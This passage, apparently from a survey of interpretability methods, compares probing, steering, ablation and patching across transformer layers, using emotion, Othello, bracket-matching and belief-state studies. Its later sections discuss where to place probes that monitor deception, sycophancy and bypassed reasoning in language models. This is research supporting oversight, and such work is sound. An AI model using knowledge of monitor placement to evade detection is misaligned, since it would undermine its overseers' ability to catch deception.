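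Wang and colleagues also conclude that the best layer to steer always falls in a narrow band, between 48% and 74% of the depth. But that band covers about a quarter of the depth, which is not very narrow, and the conclusion is based on only three models. In MiniCPM, steering four layers had no clear effect, so the position of its best layer may be mostly noise. Steering also worked mostly for joy. When GPT-5.5 judged a larger set of Qwen's texts, steering raised the score for joy by 0.25 but the scores for sadness and anger by only about 0.02.

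Their explanation is that steering works best once the model has formed the emotion but before it has turned it into words. The logit lens supports the timing in Qwen, where the word for the emotion typically entered the top 50 predictions at layer 23. They also propose a formula in which the effect at layer l grows with the probe's accuracy and with the number of layers still to come:

effect(l) ∝ max(0, accuracy(l) − θ) × max(0, last layer − l − τ)

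With θ and τ fitted separately to each model, the formula predicts that the best steering layer is 20 in Qwen (actual: 20), 16 in Phi-4 (actual: 15) and 10 in MiniCPM (actual: 19). The Qwen and Phi-4 results are weak support for the formula because two adjustable parameters can easily match one peak, and the MiniCPM result contradicts it.

The gap between the best layer for reading a concept and the best layer for steering it varies across studies of other concepts and models. For preferences, Gilg and colleagues' probes worked best at layer 32 and steering at layer 23. In speech models, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found both a large gap and a small one. For the speaker's gender in Whisper, the best layers were 9 for reading and 23 for steering, and the reading and steering curves were uncorrelated. For the speaker's age in HuBERT, the best layers were 13 and 12, and the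 curves had a correlation of 0.64.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) gives the best evidence that reading can guide steering. It ranks layers by d′, a measure from signal detection theory that divides the distance between two groups' average scores by their spread. On multiple-choice questions about several behaviours in three models, steering at the layer with the highest d′ produced a median of 83% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers raised this to 97%, with 15 runs instead of 110. Because d′ has no upper limit, it can distinguish layers even when probes at all of them are nearly perfect. This may be why it does better here than probe accuracy did in the emotion study.

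When a probe performs almost equally well across layers, its best layer is hard to identify. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), probes for truthfulness and sentiment at a layer chosen in advance had an AUROC within 0.006 of the best layer's. A difference between the best layers for probing and steering means little if a probe would work about as well at the steering layer.

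### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives a clearer example of the difference between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses, partly because the task is so simple. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count one to ten black shapes. The model cuts an image into patches, treats each patch like a token, and takes its answer from an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the patches.

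In one experiment, researchers used two images that shared a shape. One image contained only that shape, and the other also contained a second shape. Patching the shared shape's activation from the two-shape image into the one-shape image in the middle layers changed the answer from 1 to 2. The activation must therefore have carried some information about the total, although probes on shape tokens did poorly in those layers. In the final layers, probes on these tokens were over 90% accurate, but patching them no longer had any effect.

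The CLS token showed a different mismatch. Probes decoded the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

How information moves between tokens plausibly explains both patching failures. Once CLS has collected the information used for the answer, later changes to the shape tokens can't affect the answer, however well a probe can read them. When a researcher patches CLS in a middle layer, later layers can still bring in the original image's count from the image patches. That failure therefore shows only that later layers can override the count in CLS, not that the count is useless.

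The middle-layer shape tokens also carried only a rough count. In another test, the source image had three shapes and the target image had one. Patching the tokens for the shape they shared raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. This fits the low probe accuracy and shows that information can influence an answer without being precise enough to determine it.

**A perfect probe at every layer.** In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether models trained on text and images use visual information to solve spatial problems given only in words. In Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model of this kind, they subtracted the average embedding of image tokens from that of text tokens and removed the resulting direction at different layers.

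At layer 5, this intervention lowered accuracy on navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points. At layer 20, it had essentially no effect on navigation (+0.8 points). A probe on the full activations distinguished the two kinds of problem perfectly at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since one task contains words like "left" and the other words like "True". The probe only had to distinguish the tasks, which is much easier than tracking a position, so its perfect score is not evidence that spatial information is equally available at every layer.

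A probe restricted to the removed direction was also perfect at layer 5, but it averaged 68% accuracy over layers 16 to 31. At layer 20, the activations varied even less along this direction than along a random one, so removing it there took away almost nothing useful. The lack of effect therefore doesn't show that layer 20 doesn't use spatial information, which may have moved to another direction by then.

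The drop at layer 5 is specific to the ablated direction, since random directions did not have the same effect, but it is less clear that the ablation damaged spatial reasoning. The navigation problems have yes-or-no answers, yet the unmodified model's accuracy was only about 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the ablation lowered it much further. A model that is wrong this often may be failing to give a usable answer, or favouring one answer, instead of losing track of position.

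Even at a layer the model uses, a probe may rely on features that hardly affect the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on statements that the model was told to answer deceptively. The researchers ranked sparse features by how closely their directions matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

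Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both longer lists changed the answer for 13% of statements, and ablating 54 such features changed it for 27%. Ablating 16 features that mattered only to the probe changed the answer for 6%, and ablating random features changed it for 1%. The probe's score moved much more when the researchers removed the probe-only features.

The difference was smaller when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other (12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones). Part of the result is also unsurprising, because features had to rank high on sensitivity to count as shared. All the tests used one layer, so they compare features but don't show which layer matters most. The results do suggest that steering with a probe's weights may work poorly even at a good layer, because much of the push can go into features that barely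 affect the output.

### Why a push can fade

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) saw this with emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model read a story and rated how happy it was from 0 to 10. Probes on the activations predicted these ratings well, and those at layer 9 did nearly as well as the best. But adding a happiness probe's weights to the activations at a single layer did not change the ratings.

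The researchers then used probes at other layers to track the added happiness through the model. The probes detected it at the steered layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. When the researchers steered layers 7 to 14 together, it lasted to the output and changed the ratings. A difference-of-means direction worked when applied at a single layer.

Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the single push. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could do this. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's addition to the stream was partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of each model and did not appear between layers further apart.

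Researchers tested whether the second layer responds to the first by scaling the first layer's output up or down before the second layer received it. The larger the output was, the more strongly the second layer counteracted it. When they removed the output completely, the second layer often added some of it back, especially early in the model.

The response also depended on direction. For a small push v along certain directions, the next layer adds approximately λ × v, which leaves

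v + λ × v = (1 + λ) × v

A λ of −1 erases v, a λ of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a λ of 0.5 makes it 50% longer. Patrawala and colleagues examined the 50 directions along which a layer's output was strongest. Where the next layer was correcting that output, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5, meaning that the next layer erased some parts of the output almost completely and amplified others.

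This could explain why probe weights failed in Llama where a difference of means worked. The probe weights may have pointed mostly along directions that the next layers erase. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that it could also explain why steering often needs large strengths. But they did not measure λ for any concept direction, so both explanations remain untested.

Alternatively, the added vector may still be in the residual stream. Probe directions change with depth, so the later layers' probes may not detect it.

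Fading at a constant rate doesn't explain why the effect of steering several layers lasted from layer 14 to the output. Suppose each later layer removed 40% of what remained of a push. A push of 10 would shrink to 0.8 over five layers. Pushes of 10 at eight consecutive layers would build up to about 25, but five layers later less than 2 would remain. Perhaps steering several layers let the layers in between compute other things from the added happiness, such as expectations about how the story ends, which then supported it. The total push was also larger, so it would be useful to compare it with steering one layer eight times as hard.

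### Compensation before any damage

Ablation has a similar problem. When researchers remove a component, others often seem to compensate, which is known as self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these other components were already counteracting the removed one, rather than switching on in response to the damage. On this account, ablation only removes what they were counteracting.

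The study used four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for a statement with the opposite answer). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct answer, and found that the contribution followed a straight line:

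contribution = a + γ × λ

They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. Suppose the main neuron contributes 6 × λ to the score of the correct answer and a single counterweight contributes 1 − 3 × λ:

| Signal λ | Main neuron | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −6 | 4 | −2 |

Removing the signal lowers the total from 4 to 1. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the neuron contributes 3, half of the real amount. If γ were −6, the total would not change, and the neuron would look unused.

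Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, 16 strengthened the signal and 13 showed no reliable relationship. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the components' contributions at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against the idea that the components are inactive until something breaks. The proportions are less general because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

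Common ablation methods also remove different amounts of signal. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average over a dataset corresponds to a λ that varies by prompt and is not necessarily 0. Two ablation sweeps on the same model can therefore give different results because one removed more signal.

Compensation is a particular problem in ablation sweeps at early and middle layers because, as in Henry's ablations, more of the model remains to make up for the loss. If an ablation at an early layer has little or no effect on the output, it could mean that the model doesn't use the concept there, or that it does and later layers restore the output.

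Measuring performance after every layer, as well as at the end, can tell these apart. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) did this for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. After some ablations, performance dropped sharply at the next layer and then recovered almost completely, so measuring only the final output would have missed the drop. In one of the models, TabPFN(2.5), performance typically did not recover after an early layer was ablated.

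## Small models whose correct internal states are known

In a large language model, nobody knows in advance at which layer a concept emerges, so when two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by training small transformers on data they generate themselves. They then know which intermediate quantities an ideal solution would compute, and which of these depend on others. If a method finds a result at an earlier layer than the quantities needed to compute it, either the method is misleading or the model solves the task in some other way.

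Models sometimes depart from the ideal solution. Darade and Thorat's models, for example, extracted digits without sending the textbook quotient to the answer positions. The ideal solution therefore only supplies hypotheses about what a model computes. But researchers can label the solution's quantities correctly for every input, which is impossible for a concept like fear.

### Up and down a tree

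In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) generated sentences from trees. A symbol at the top expands into two or three symbols, each of these expands again, and after three levels the symbols are the tokens of the sentence. The model has to predict the last token from all the others without being given the tree.

The best possible method for this task is the inside-outside algorithm. Here is a smaller example with two levels, where each symbol expands in one of two equally likely ways:

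S → P Q or Q P

P → a b or b a

Q → a a or b b

Suppose the sentence begins "a b a". Given only the third token, the last token is equally likely to be "a" (if the second pair comes from Q) or "b" (if it comes from P). The inside pass works up the tree and computes the probability that each symbol produces the tokens below it. The outside pass works back down and computes the joint probability that a symbol is at a given place and the rest of the sentence is as observed.

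| Pass | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | P produces "a b" | 1/2 |
| Inside | Q produces "a b" | 0 |
| Outside | Second pair is Q, first pair is "a b" | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Outside | Second pair is P, first pair is "a b" | 1/2 × 0 = 0 |
| Outside | Last token is "a", the rest is "a b a" | 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 |
| Outside | Last token is "b", the rest is "a b a" | 0 × 1/2 = 0 |

The last token must be "a". The first pair settles this, but only by way of the top of the tree.

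When symbols can expand into two or three others, the algorithm must also determine which tokens belong together. Three neighbouring tokens may match a rule by chance. The inside pass keeps such a group as a candidate, and the outside pass gives it no weight if it can't be part of a complete tree. Parley's grammar allows 1,872 tree shapes.

### Three levels in three, six or twelve layers

Parley trained some models on sentences that all had the same tree shape, with three branches at every node and 27 tokens, and others on sentences of many shapes. Both groups were tested on the three-branch shape. At each layer, one probe predicted the last token from the activation at the final position. Other probes predicted the hidden symbols above groups of earlier tokens, the most abstract being the symbol above the first nine tokens.

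| Training data | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One tree shape | 3 | The last-token probe reaches the best loss possible with one, two and three levels of rules after layers 1, 2 and 3 |
| Many tree shapes | 3 | The model never reaches the best loss |
| Many tree shapes | 6 | Probes read the most abstract symbol at full accuracy by layer 3, and the prediction improves afterwards |
| Many tree shapes | 12 | The same, but by layer 6 |

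In the first row, each layer handles one more level of the tree, the closest any study comes to one layer per step. But the model has exactly as many layers as the tree has levels, and the tokens are always grouped the same way.

With many shapes, three layers were not enough, even when Parley widened the model and trained it for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures that the minimum is four. The failure is consistent with the extra computation needed to choose between groupings, though it doesn't prove that no three-layer solution exists. Six layers made training better and more stable, and twelve brought almost no further benefit.

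The last two rows are the most useful for locating concepts in larger models. The data and the symbol were the same, yet probe accuracy levelled off at layer 3 in the shallower model and layer 6 in the twelve-layer model. The twelve-layer model spread the computation over more layers instead of finishing it early. This supports comparing models by relative depth, although the evidence comes from only two models, and the deeper one was also half as wide.

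The split between the two halves resembles the inside and outside passes, and also the stages that Lad and colleagues propose for language models. But Parley probed for the hidden symbols rather than the probabilities that the algorithm computes, and did not intervene on the activations. The results therefore support a two-phase computation but do not establish that it is the inside-outside algorithm. The model was also trained to predict only the last token, so the earlier positions only had to supply information for that prediction. In an ordinary language model, each position must also predict the token that follows it.

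### What a bracket model uses

Sharma and colleagues did intervene, in the two-layer bracket models described earlier. Their main models had one attention head per layer and handled 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. These models closed 98.2% to 100% of brackets correctly when the matching opening bracket was at least ten tokens back.

Three quantities describe the state of such a sequence. Nesting depth is the number of open brackets, so it runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 over "([{}])". Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. The top of the stack is the most recent bracket still open, and it alone determines which bracket may close next. Probes recovered the top of the stack perfectly, depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with one of 0.35. The interventions had very different effects on accuracy for distant pairs:

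| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Same intervention at random |
|---|---|---|
| Remove two distance directions from the stream | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Remove eight distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| Block attention to the top of the stack | −0.967 | −0.014 |

Removing the depth direction also had no effect in the models trained on harder versions of the task. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model uses the top of the stack but not depth or distance, even though both can be decoded.

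The result for the top of the stack is convincing, but the contrast is less clean than the table suggests because it compares removing a direction from the stream with blocking attention. Removing the top-of-stack direction from the stream also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. In addition, Sharma and colleagues fitted the depth and distance probes to the output of the last layer. If they removed the directions there too, attention had already fetched the right bracket, so the model no longer needed depth or distance to find it.

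Another of their experiments suggests that the model may use these directions earlier. Attention weights are computed by comparing queries and keys, which are vectors computed from the stream. Removing between 8 and 32 of the probes' directions from these vectors lowered attention to the top of the stack by 0.78 to 0.89. The effect is large, but without a comparison to random directions it is unclear how much of it is specific to depth and distance. An ablation at one point in a model can therefore miss a use at another point, even in a two-layer model.

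In the patching experiment described earlier, full recovery after the second layer's attention step was inevitable, because everything after that step depends only on the restored position. Only the failure to recover just before that step is informative.

The layer also differed between training runs. One model that started from different random weights reached similar accuracy by looking up the bracket in its first layer instead of its second. The layer also varied when Sharma and colleagues trained models to match a verb to its subject across distracting nouns. In three of four runs, blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth run, accuracy fell to chance only when they blocked the link in both layers. So there may be no single correct layer, even for a fixed architecture and task.

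### A game board that fills in gradually

Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. The model's input doesn't include the board, but the moves determine it completely.

*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates above 20% at every layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labelled each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. Linear probes then did much better:

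| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares correct (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Discs just flipped (F1, %) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The paper numbers these columns from 0 and defines 0 as the stream before any layer. That definition can't be right for the first row, because the paper's own test on the embedding distinguished empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time. The columns are probably the outputs of the eight layers.

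With the black and white labels, accuracy stayed near 75% at almost every depth. A researcher who had tried only those labels would have concluded that the model's representation of the board hardly develops across the layers. So even a researcher who knows the correct state has to choose labels that match how the model represents it.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how much of the board one can predict without working out any flips. A classifier given only which player placed each disc, and when, got 81% of squares right with the labels that Nanda and colleagues used. The probes at layer 1 recover about half of the remaining 19 percentage points, (90.9 − 81)/(100 − 81), and those at layer 7 recover 98% of them. With black and white labels, the classifier gets 80% of squares right, which is more than the linear probe does, so the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks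 flips.

Under the 95% rule used earlier, the board appears at layer 2. But if errors on different squares were independent, a per-square accuracy of 94.8% would give a completely correct board only about 3% of the time, compared with 77% at 99.6% accuracy. Parts of the board also become readable at different points. Probes separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the first attention step, which makes sense because a square stays occupied once someone has played there.

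*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, that the model first updates the board and then works out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by comparing the first layer where probes got every square right with the first layer where the logit lens gave all the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often came first. This was still true when they required the probes to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut.

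The model still used its representation of the board in such positions. When Nanda and colleagues shifted the residual stream along the directions for a changed board, the average number of wrong move predictions fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The shifts worked only when applied at enough layers, which is further evidence that the board isn't represented at a single layer. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe also succeeds on an Othello model with one layer, so the gradual improvement doesn't mean that the task requires eight.

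### A belief spread over several layers

A hidden Markov process moves at random between a few hidden states and produces a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. For example, suppose two states are equally likely, and the first produces a "1" 90% of the time and the second 20%. After a "1", the probability of the first state is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82.

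In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers on such processes and used linear regression to recover the correct belief from the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the regression recovered it from individual layers, including the last.

Another process repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third, which is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. Here the regression failed at every individual layer but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all layers into one vector. A researcher testing one layer at a time would have concluded that the model lacks the belief state.

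They explain this by what the model has to predict. After the first bit of a group, the next bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, so the last layer can drop the difference. The model must still keep the first bit somewhere to predict the third. This explains why the last layer may lack the full belief, but not why every other layer does too. Some of the improvement may come from the length of the joined vector, which gives the regression several times as many inputs, because the held-out test covered only the three-state process.

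Even a single layer can compute the correct beliefs in more than one step. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined a one-layer model of the three-state process. After attention, the activations formed an intricate pattern that did not match the correct beliefs. The MLP then turned it into one that did. Attention adds up separate contributions from the earlier tokens, whereas in a correct update the effect of each token depends on the others.

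### From small models to large ones

The layer numbers from these studies don't carry over to large language models. A large model has far more layers than any one of these tasks needs, and Parley's deeper models show that spare layers change where a result becomes readable. A large model also learns many tasks at once, and most concepts have no known correct algorithm to compare it with. The methods' failures carry over much better, because if a probe or an ablation can mislead in a two-layer model with a known answer, there is little reason to trust it more in an eighty-layer model.

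Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, tested this step directly by giving ordinary language models sequences from hidden Markov processes. The correct beliefs were known, but no single standard algorithm matched the predictions of the 12 models in all 75 settings. In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, a probe could read the belief almost perfectly from layer 1 onward if it used enough dimensions of the activations.

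However, for a process whose state changed slowly, replacing the entire stream at the current token in layers 0 to 2 did not shift the prediction towards the other sequence's belief. Later layers could probably still get information about the original sequence from earlier tokens, as with the CLS token in the shape-counting model. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was decodable, but patching failed at every layer. A patch near the end of a model should reproduce the other run's prediction, so the failure there suggests that OLMo's predictions did not match the correct belief.

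Researchers can also put a known state into realistic text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while steering it at each token along one of eight unrelated sparse features. The features were arranged in a ring, and about every 20 tokens the active feature switched to one of its neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 12-layer model on the text alone.

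At its best layer, a probe identified the active feature 57.7% of the time. An ideal observer with full access to the model that wrote the text was right 76.2% of the time, and guessing would give 12.5%. The probe's estimates had an R² of 0.49 with the ideal observer's beliefs, compared with 0.41 for a control model trained on text where the feature could jump to any of the others. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the features, and only a small part from learning the order in which they change. The control is possible only because Jerpelea chose that order. The same design could test whether patching and sparse features identify the same layers as the probes.

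## Choosing a layer, or several, for a given purpose

The best layer depends on the purpose. A monitor needs a layer where a probe works well on new texts, even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads there. Steering needs a layer where changing the activations changes what later layers do. An explanation must identify the step that adds the information, and a claim of first emergence must identify the earliest layer that meets a stated criterion. These layers can be far apart, as the gaps between the best layers for reading and steering showed.

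### A procedure for each purpose

To choose a layer for detecting a concept:

1. Collect labelled texts from two sources. Split the first into training and selection texts, keeping matched pairs or answers to the same question together. Set the second source aside.
2. At every layer, train a probe on the token that the monitor will read, and measure its AUROC on the selection texts.
3. As a control, train a classifier that sees only the words.
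4. Pick a layer from the flat part of the curve and test it once on the second source.

The choice is poor if the word-only classifier does about as well, or if the probe does much worse on the second source. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shows why the second source matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe for deception had a cross-validated AUROC of at least .996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so scores on the training texts barely distinguished these layers. At layer 12, the best probe scored .992 on one new set of texts but only .706 on another. The honest and deceptive replies were identical in training and in the first new set, where only the instructions differed, but the replies themselves differed in the second new set.

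To choose a layer for steering:

1. Estimate a direction at each layer and add it there, at the same fraction of the stream's length.
2. Measure the behaviour itself, in text that the model writes, on prompts kept apart from the final test.
3. As controls, add random directions of the same length, and check how much steering disturbs unrelated text.
4. If the plan is to steer several layers, test them together.

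The choice fails if random directions work as well, or if the behaviour changes only when the text becomes incoherent.

The same study illustrates the second and fourth steps. It chose which layers to steer based on how far steering shifted the model's yes-or-no answer about whether a transcript showed the behaviour. For high-stakes situations, steering at double strength moved this answer on real conversations by 1.34 times the normal gap between low and high stakes. But when the model wrote its own replies, a judge model's rating of the behaviour rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a ten-point scale.

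For sycophancy, layers 6 to 10 had the largest sum of effects when steered one at a time. Steering all five together at the same strength was probably too much. It moved the yes-or-no answer in the wrong direction, and although the model's replies scored 9.71 out of 10 for sycophancy, they scored only 2.88 for coherence, compared with 9.67 at half the strength.

To find the layer that performs a computation:

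1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the quantity of interest.
2. At each layer, patch the attention output and the MLP output separately, and record whether the answer changes.
3. As a control, patch from prompts that differ in something the computation should ignore.
4. Remove the same output in ordinary runs and check whether the answer gets worse.

The explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete, if the control patches change the answer just as often, or if patching the residual stream just before the step already transfers the answer at that position. If removing the step doesn't change the answer, that is weaker evidence against the explanation, because other components may compensate.

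*Steering at the Source* (2026) applies a similar idea to personality traits. It takes steering vectors from the outputs of individual attention and MLP steps, so each vector contains only what that step adds. Steering these outputs substantially strengthened a trait only at the attention step in layer 20 of a Qwen model (layer 19 for the tendency to hallucinate) and layer 14 of a Llama model. This narrows the search far more than steering the whole stream does, but the removal test is still needed to show that the unsteered model relies on those steps.

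To support a claim of first emergence:

1. Before the experiment, fix the token, the criterion and the smallest difference from the baseline that will count.
2. Measure every layer, including the embedding, on prompts with matched wording.
3. As controls, use a word-only classifier and the same probe on an untrained copy of the model.
4. Take the first layer that passes, provided that the next two pass as well.
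5. Repeat the measurement with new texts.

If the embedding already passes the test for a concept, the concept's emergence can't be attributed to any later layer. The evidence supports a range of layers at best when the onset moves by several layers on new texts.

Setting a minimum difference matters because a purely statistical threshold makes the onset depend on the number of test texts. In the earlier twelve-layer example, layer 4 was the first to pass the threshold of .69. With 100 times as many test texts, the standard error would shrink from .02 to .002 and the threshold would fall to .654. Layer 3, with an accuracy of .66, would then pass, even though the model is the same.

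Requiring positive results at three layers in a row guards against false alarms. If a concept is absent from the first ten layers and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − .95¹⁰, or about 40%, when the tests are independent. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which lowers that chance but makes three false positives in a row more likely than they would be if the tests were independent.

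### Many layers are almost equally good

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured probing and steering at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the model, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. From three eighths of the depth upward, AUROC varied by at most .04 for any one concept in any one model. That is why the layer chosen in advance, at about 44% of the depth, came within .006 of the best.

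Steering varied far more. Here are some of the results for the Llama model, which has 32 layers:

| Layer | Truthfulness: AUROC | Truthfulness: steering effect | Sentiment: AUROC | Sentiment: steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .886 | −0.016 | .915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | .946 | 0.455 | .971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | .960 | 0.333 | .980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | .959 | 0.194 | .977 | 1.109 |
| 20 | .948 | 0.065 | .970 | 1.097 |
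| 28 | .937 | 0.011 | .964 | 1.135 |

Probes for truthfulness worked about equally well at layers 10 and 20, but steering at layer 10 had seven times the effect of steering at layer 20. Layer 14, which was chosen in advance, was the best of the ten layers for reading both concepts, but steering there produced only about three quarters of the largest steering effect for each concept.

The two steering columns also show how much the best layer depends on the measure. For truthfulness, the effect is the change in the model's preference for a true answer over a false one, summed over all the words of each answer. For sentiment, it is the change in the odds of words such as "great" over words such as "awful" as the next token. Steering at a late layer can raise the scores of those words directly, which may be why steering sentiment still works at layer 28. A test on whole paragraphs might favour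 earlier layers.

For detection, other choices often matter more than the layer. When the same researchers used a probe's highest score across all tokens instead of its score on the last token, the AUROC fell by .04 to .10. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, much more than the choice of layer. So a researcher with limited time should probably work on prompts, tokens and test texts before refining the layer.

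The last layer is an exception to this tolerance. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) trained probes for truth on seven sizes of Qwen2.5. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, and using it instead of the last layer lowered the probe's error by 0.018 to 0.085.

### The cost of picking the winner

The usual way to choose a layer is to test all of them and report the highest score. This inflates the score, because the layer that scores highest does so partly by chance on the texts used in the test.

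Suppose the probes at all twelve layers of a model have the same true accuracy, and each measurement has a standard error of .02. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twelve measurements exceeds the true accuracy by 1.63 standard errors on average, or .033. With 80 layers, the excess is about .049. In practice, researchers test all the layers on the same texts, so the errors are correlated. If the errors at every pair of layers have correlation ρ, the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For ρ = .9 and twelve layers, the excess is .010.

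Choosing the best layer and reporting its accuracy on the same data tends to overstate that accuracy. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers in each model and divided the words it tested into three groups. For each group, it chose the layer that did best on the other two and recorded that layer's accuracy on that group. The highest accuracy over all layers exceeded this fairer estimate by .001 to .019, depending on the task. An excess of .01 makes little difference to a monitor, but it is larger than many of the gaps researchers use to rank layers.

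The number of layers tried matters too. A preliminary version of the same study probed every fourth layer, so deeper models had more chances to score well by chance. That could make larger models look better even if they weren't, so the final version probes twelve layers in every model.

Choosing a layer on separate data keeps its score from being inflated, but the choice can still be arbitrary. To measure how arbitrary it is, a researcher can resample the selection texts many times, with replacement, and choose a layer each time. If layer 9 is chosen in 30% of the resamples and layers 7, 8, 10 and 11 in most of the others, the researcher should report "layers 7 to 11". Each draw has to take a whole question or pair, because related texts don't provide independent evidence.

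Another way to get a range is to keep every layer whose difference from the best one could be due to chance. The comparison should be paired, text by text, since a difficult text is usually difficult at every layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports that the 95% intervals of its chosen layers overlapped those of the best layers, but this is weaker evidence of a tie than a paired comparison. For truthfulness and sentiment, the researchers couldn't make a paired comparison from the sweep because they had not saved the scores of individual texts. When they instead chose the probe's direction on one set of held-out texts and tested it on another, the largest gap was still .006.

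Sometimes a range of layers is a more natural result than a single layer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) probed a 42-layer model for signs that it had bypassed its written reasoning. In tests that kept all versions of a question in the same group, accuracy was about 80% at layers 10 to 25, so naming one of those layers would add nothing.

### Selection rules in use

The study of safety-relevant behaviours uses the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on its training data. This gave layer 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy. The test texts play no part in the choice, so it cannot inflate the final test results. However, the preference for earlier layers only breaks exact ties. For deception, layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000, so the study used layer 12, although layer 11 scored at most a few thousandths lower. Taking the earliest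 layer within one standard error of the best would be less sensitive to such small differences.

The researchers also chose the layers with a difference-of-means probe, then compared that probe with other kinds on the same layers. They describe this as a mild bias in favour of the difference-of-means probe.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) introduced directions for traits such as sycophancy, found by comparing responses that show a trait with responses that don't. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the final vector comes from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. That rule is sensible for steering if the researcher also checks the quality of the generated text. But Anthropic also uses persona vectors for monitoring, and the rule doesn't test how well a trait can be detected from a layer's activations.

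*PERSONA* (2026) applied the rule to ten personality vectors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It tried layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, and layer 20 was best on average and for eight of the ten vectors. This is good evidence for steering somewhere around layer 20. It doesn't show that layer 20 is better than 18 or 22, which weren't tested, and a single steering strength may have suited some layers more than others.

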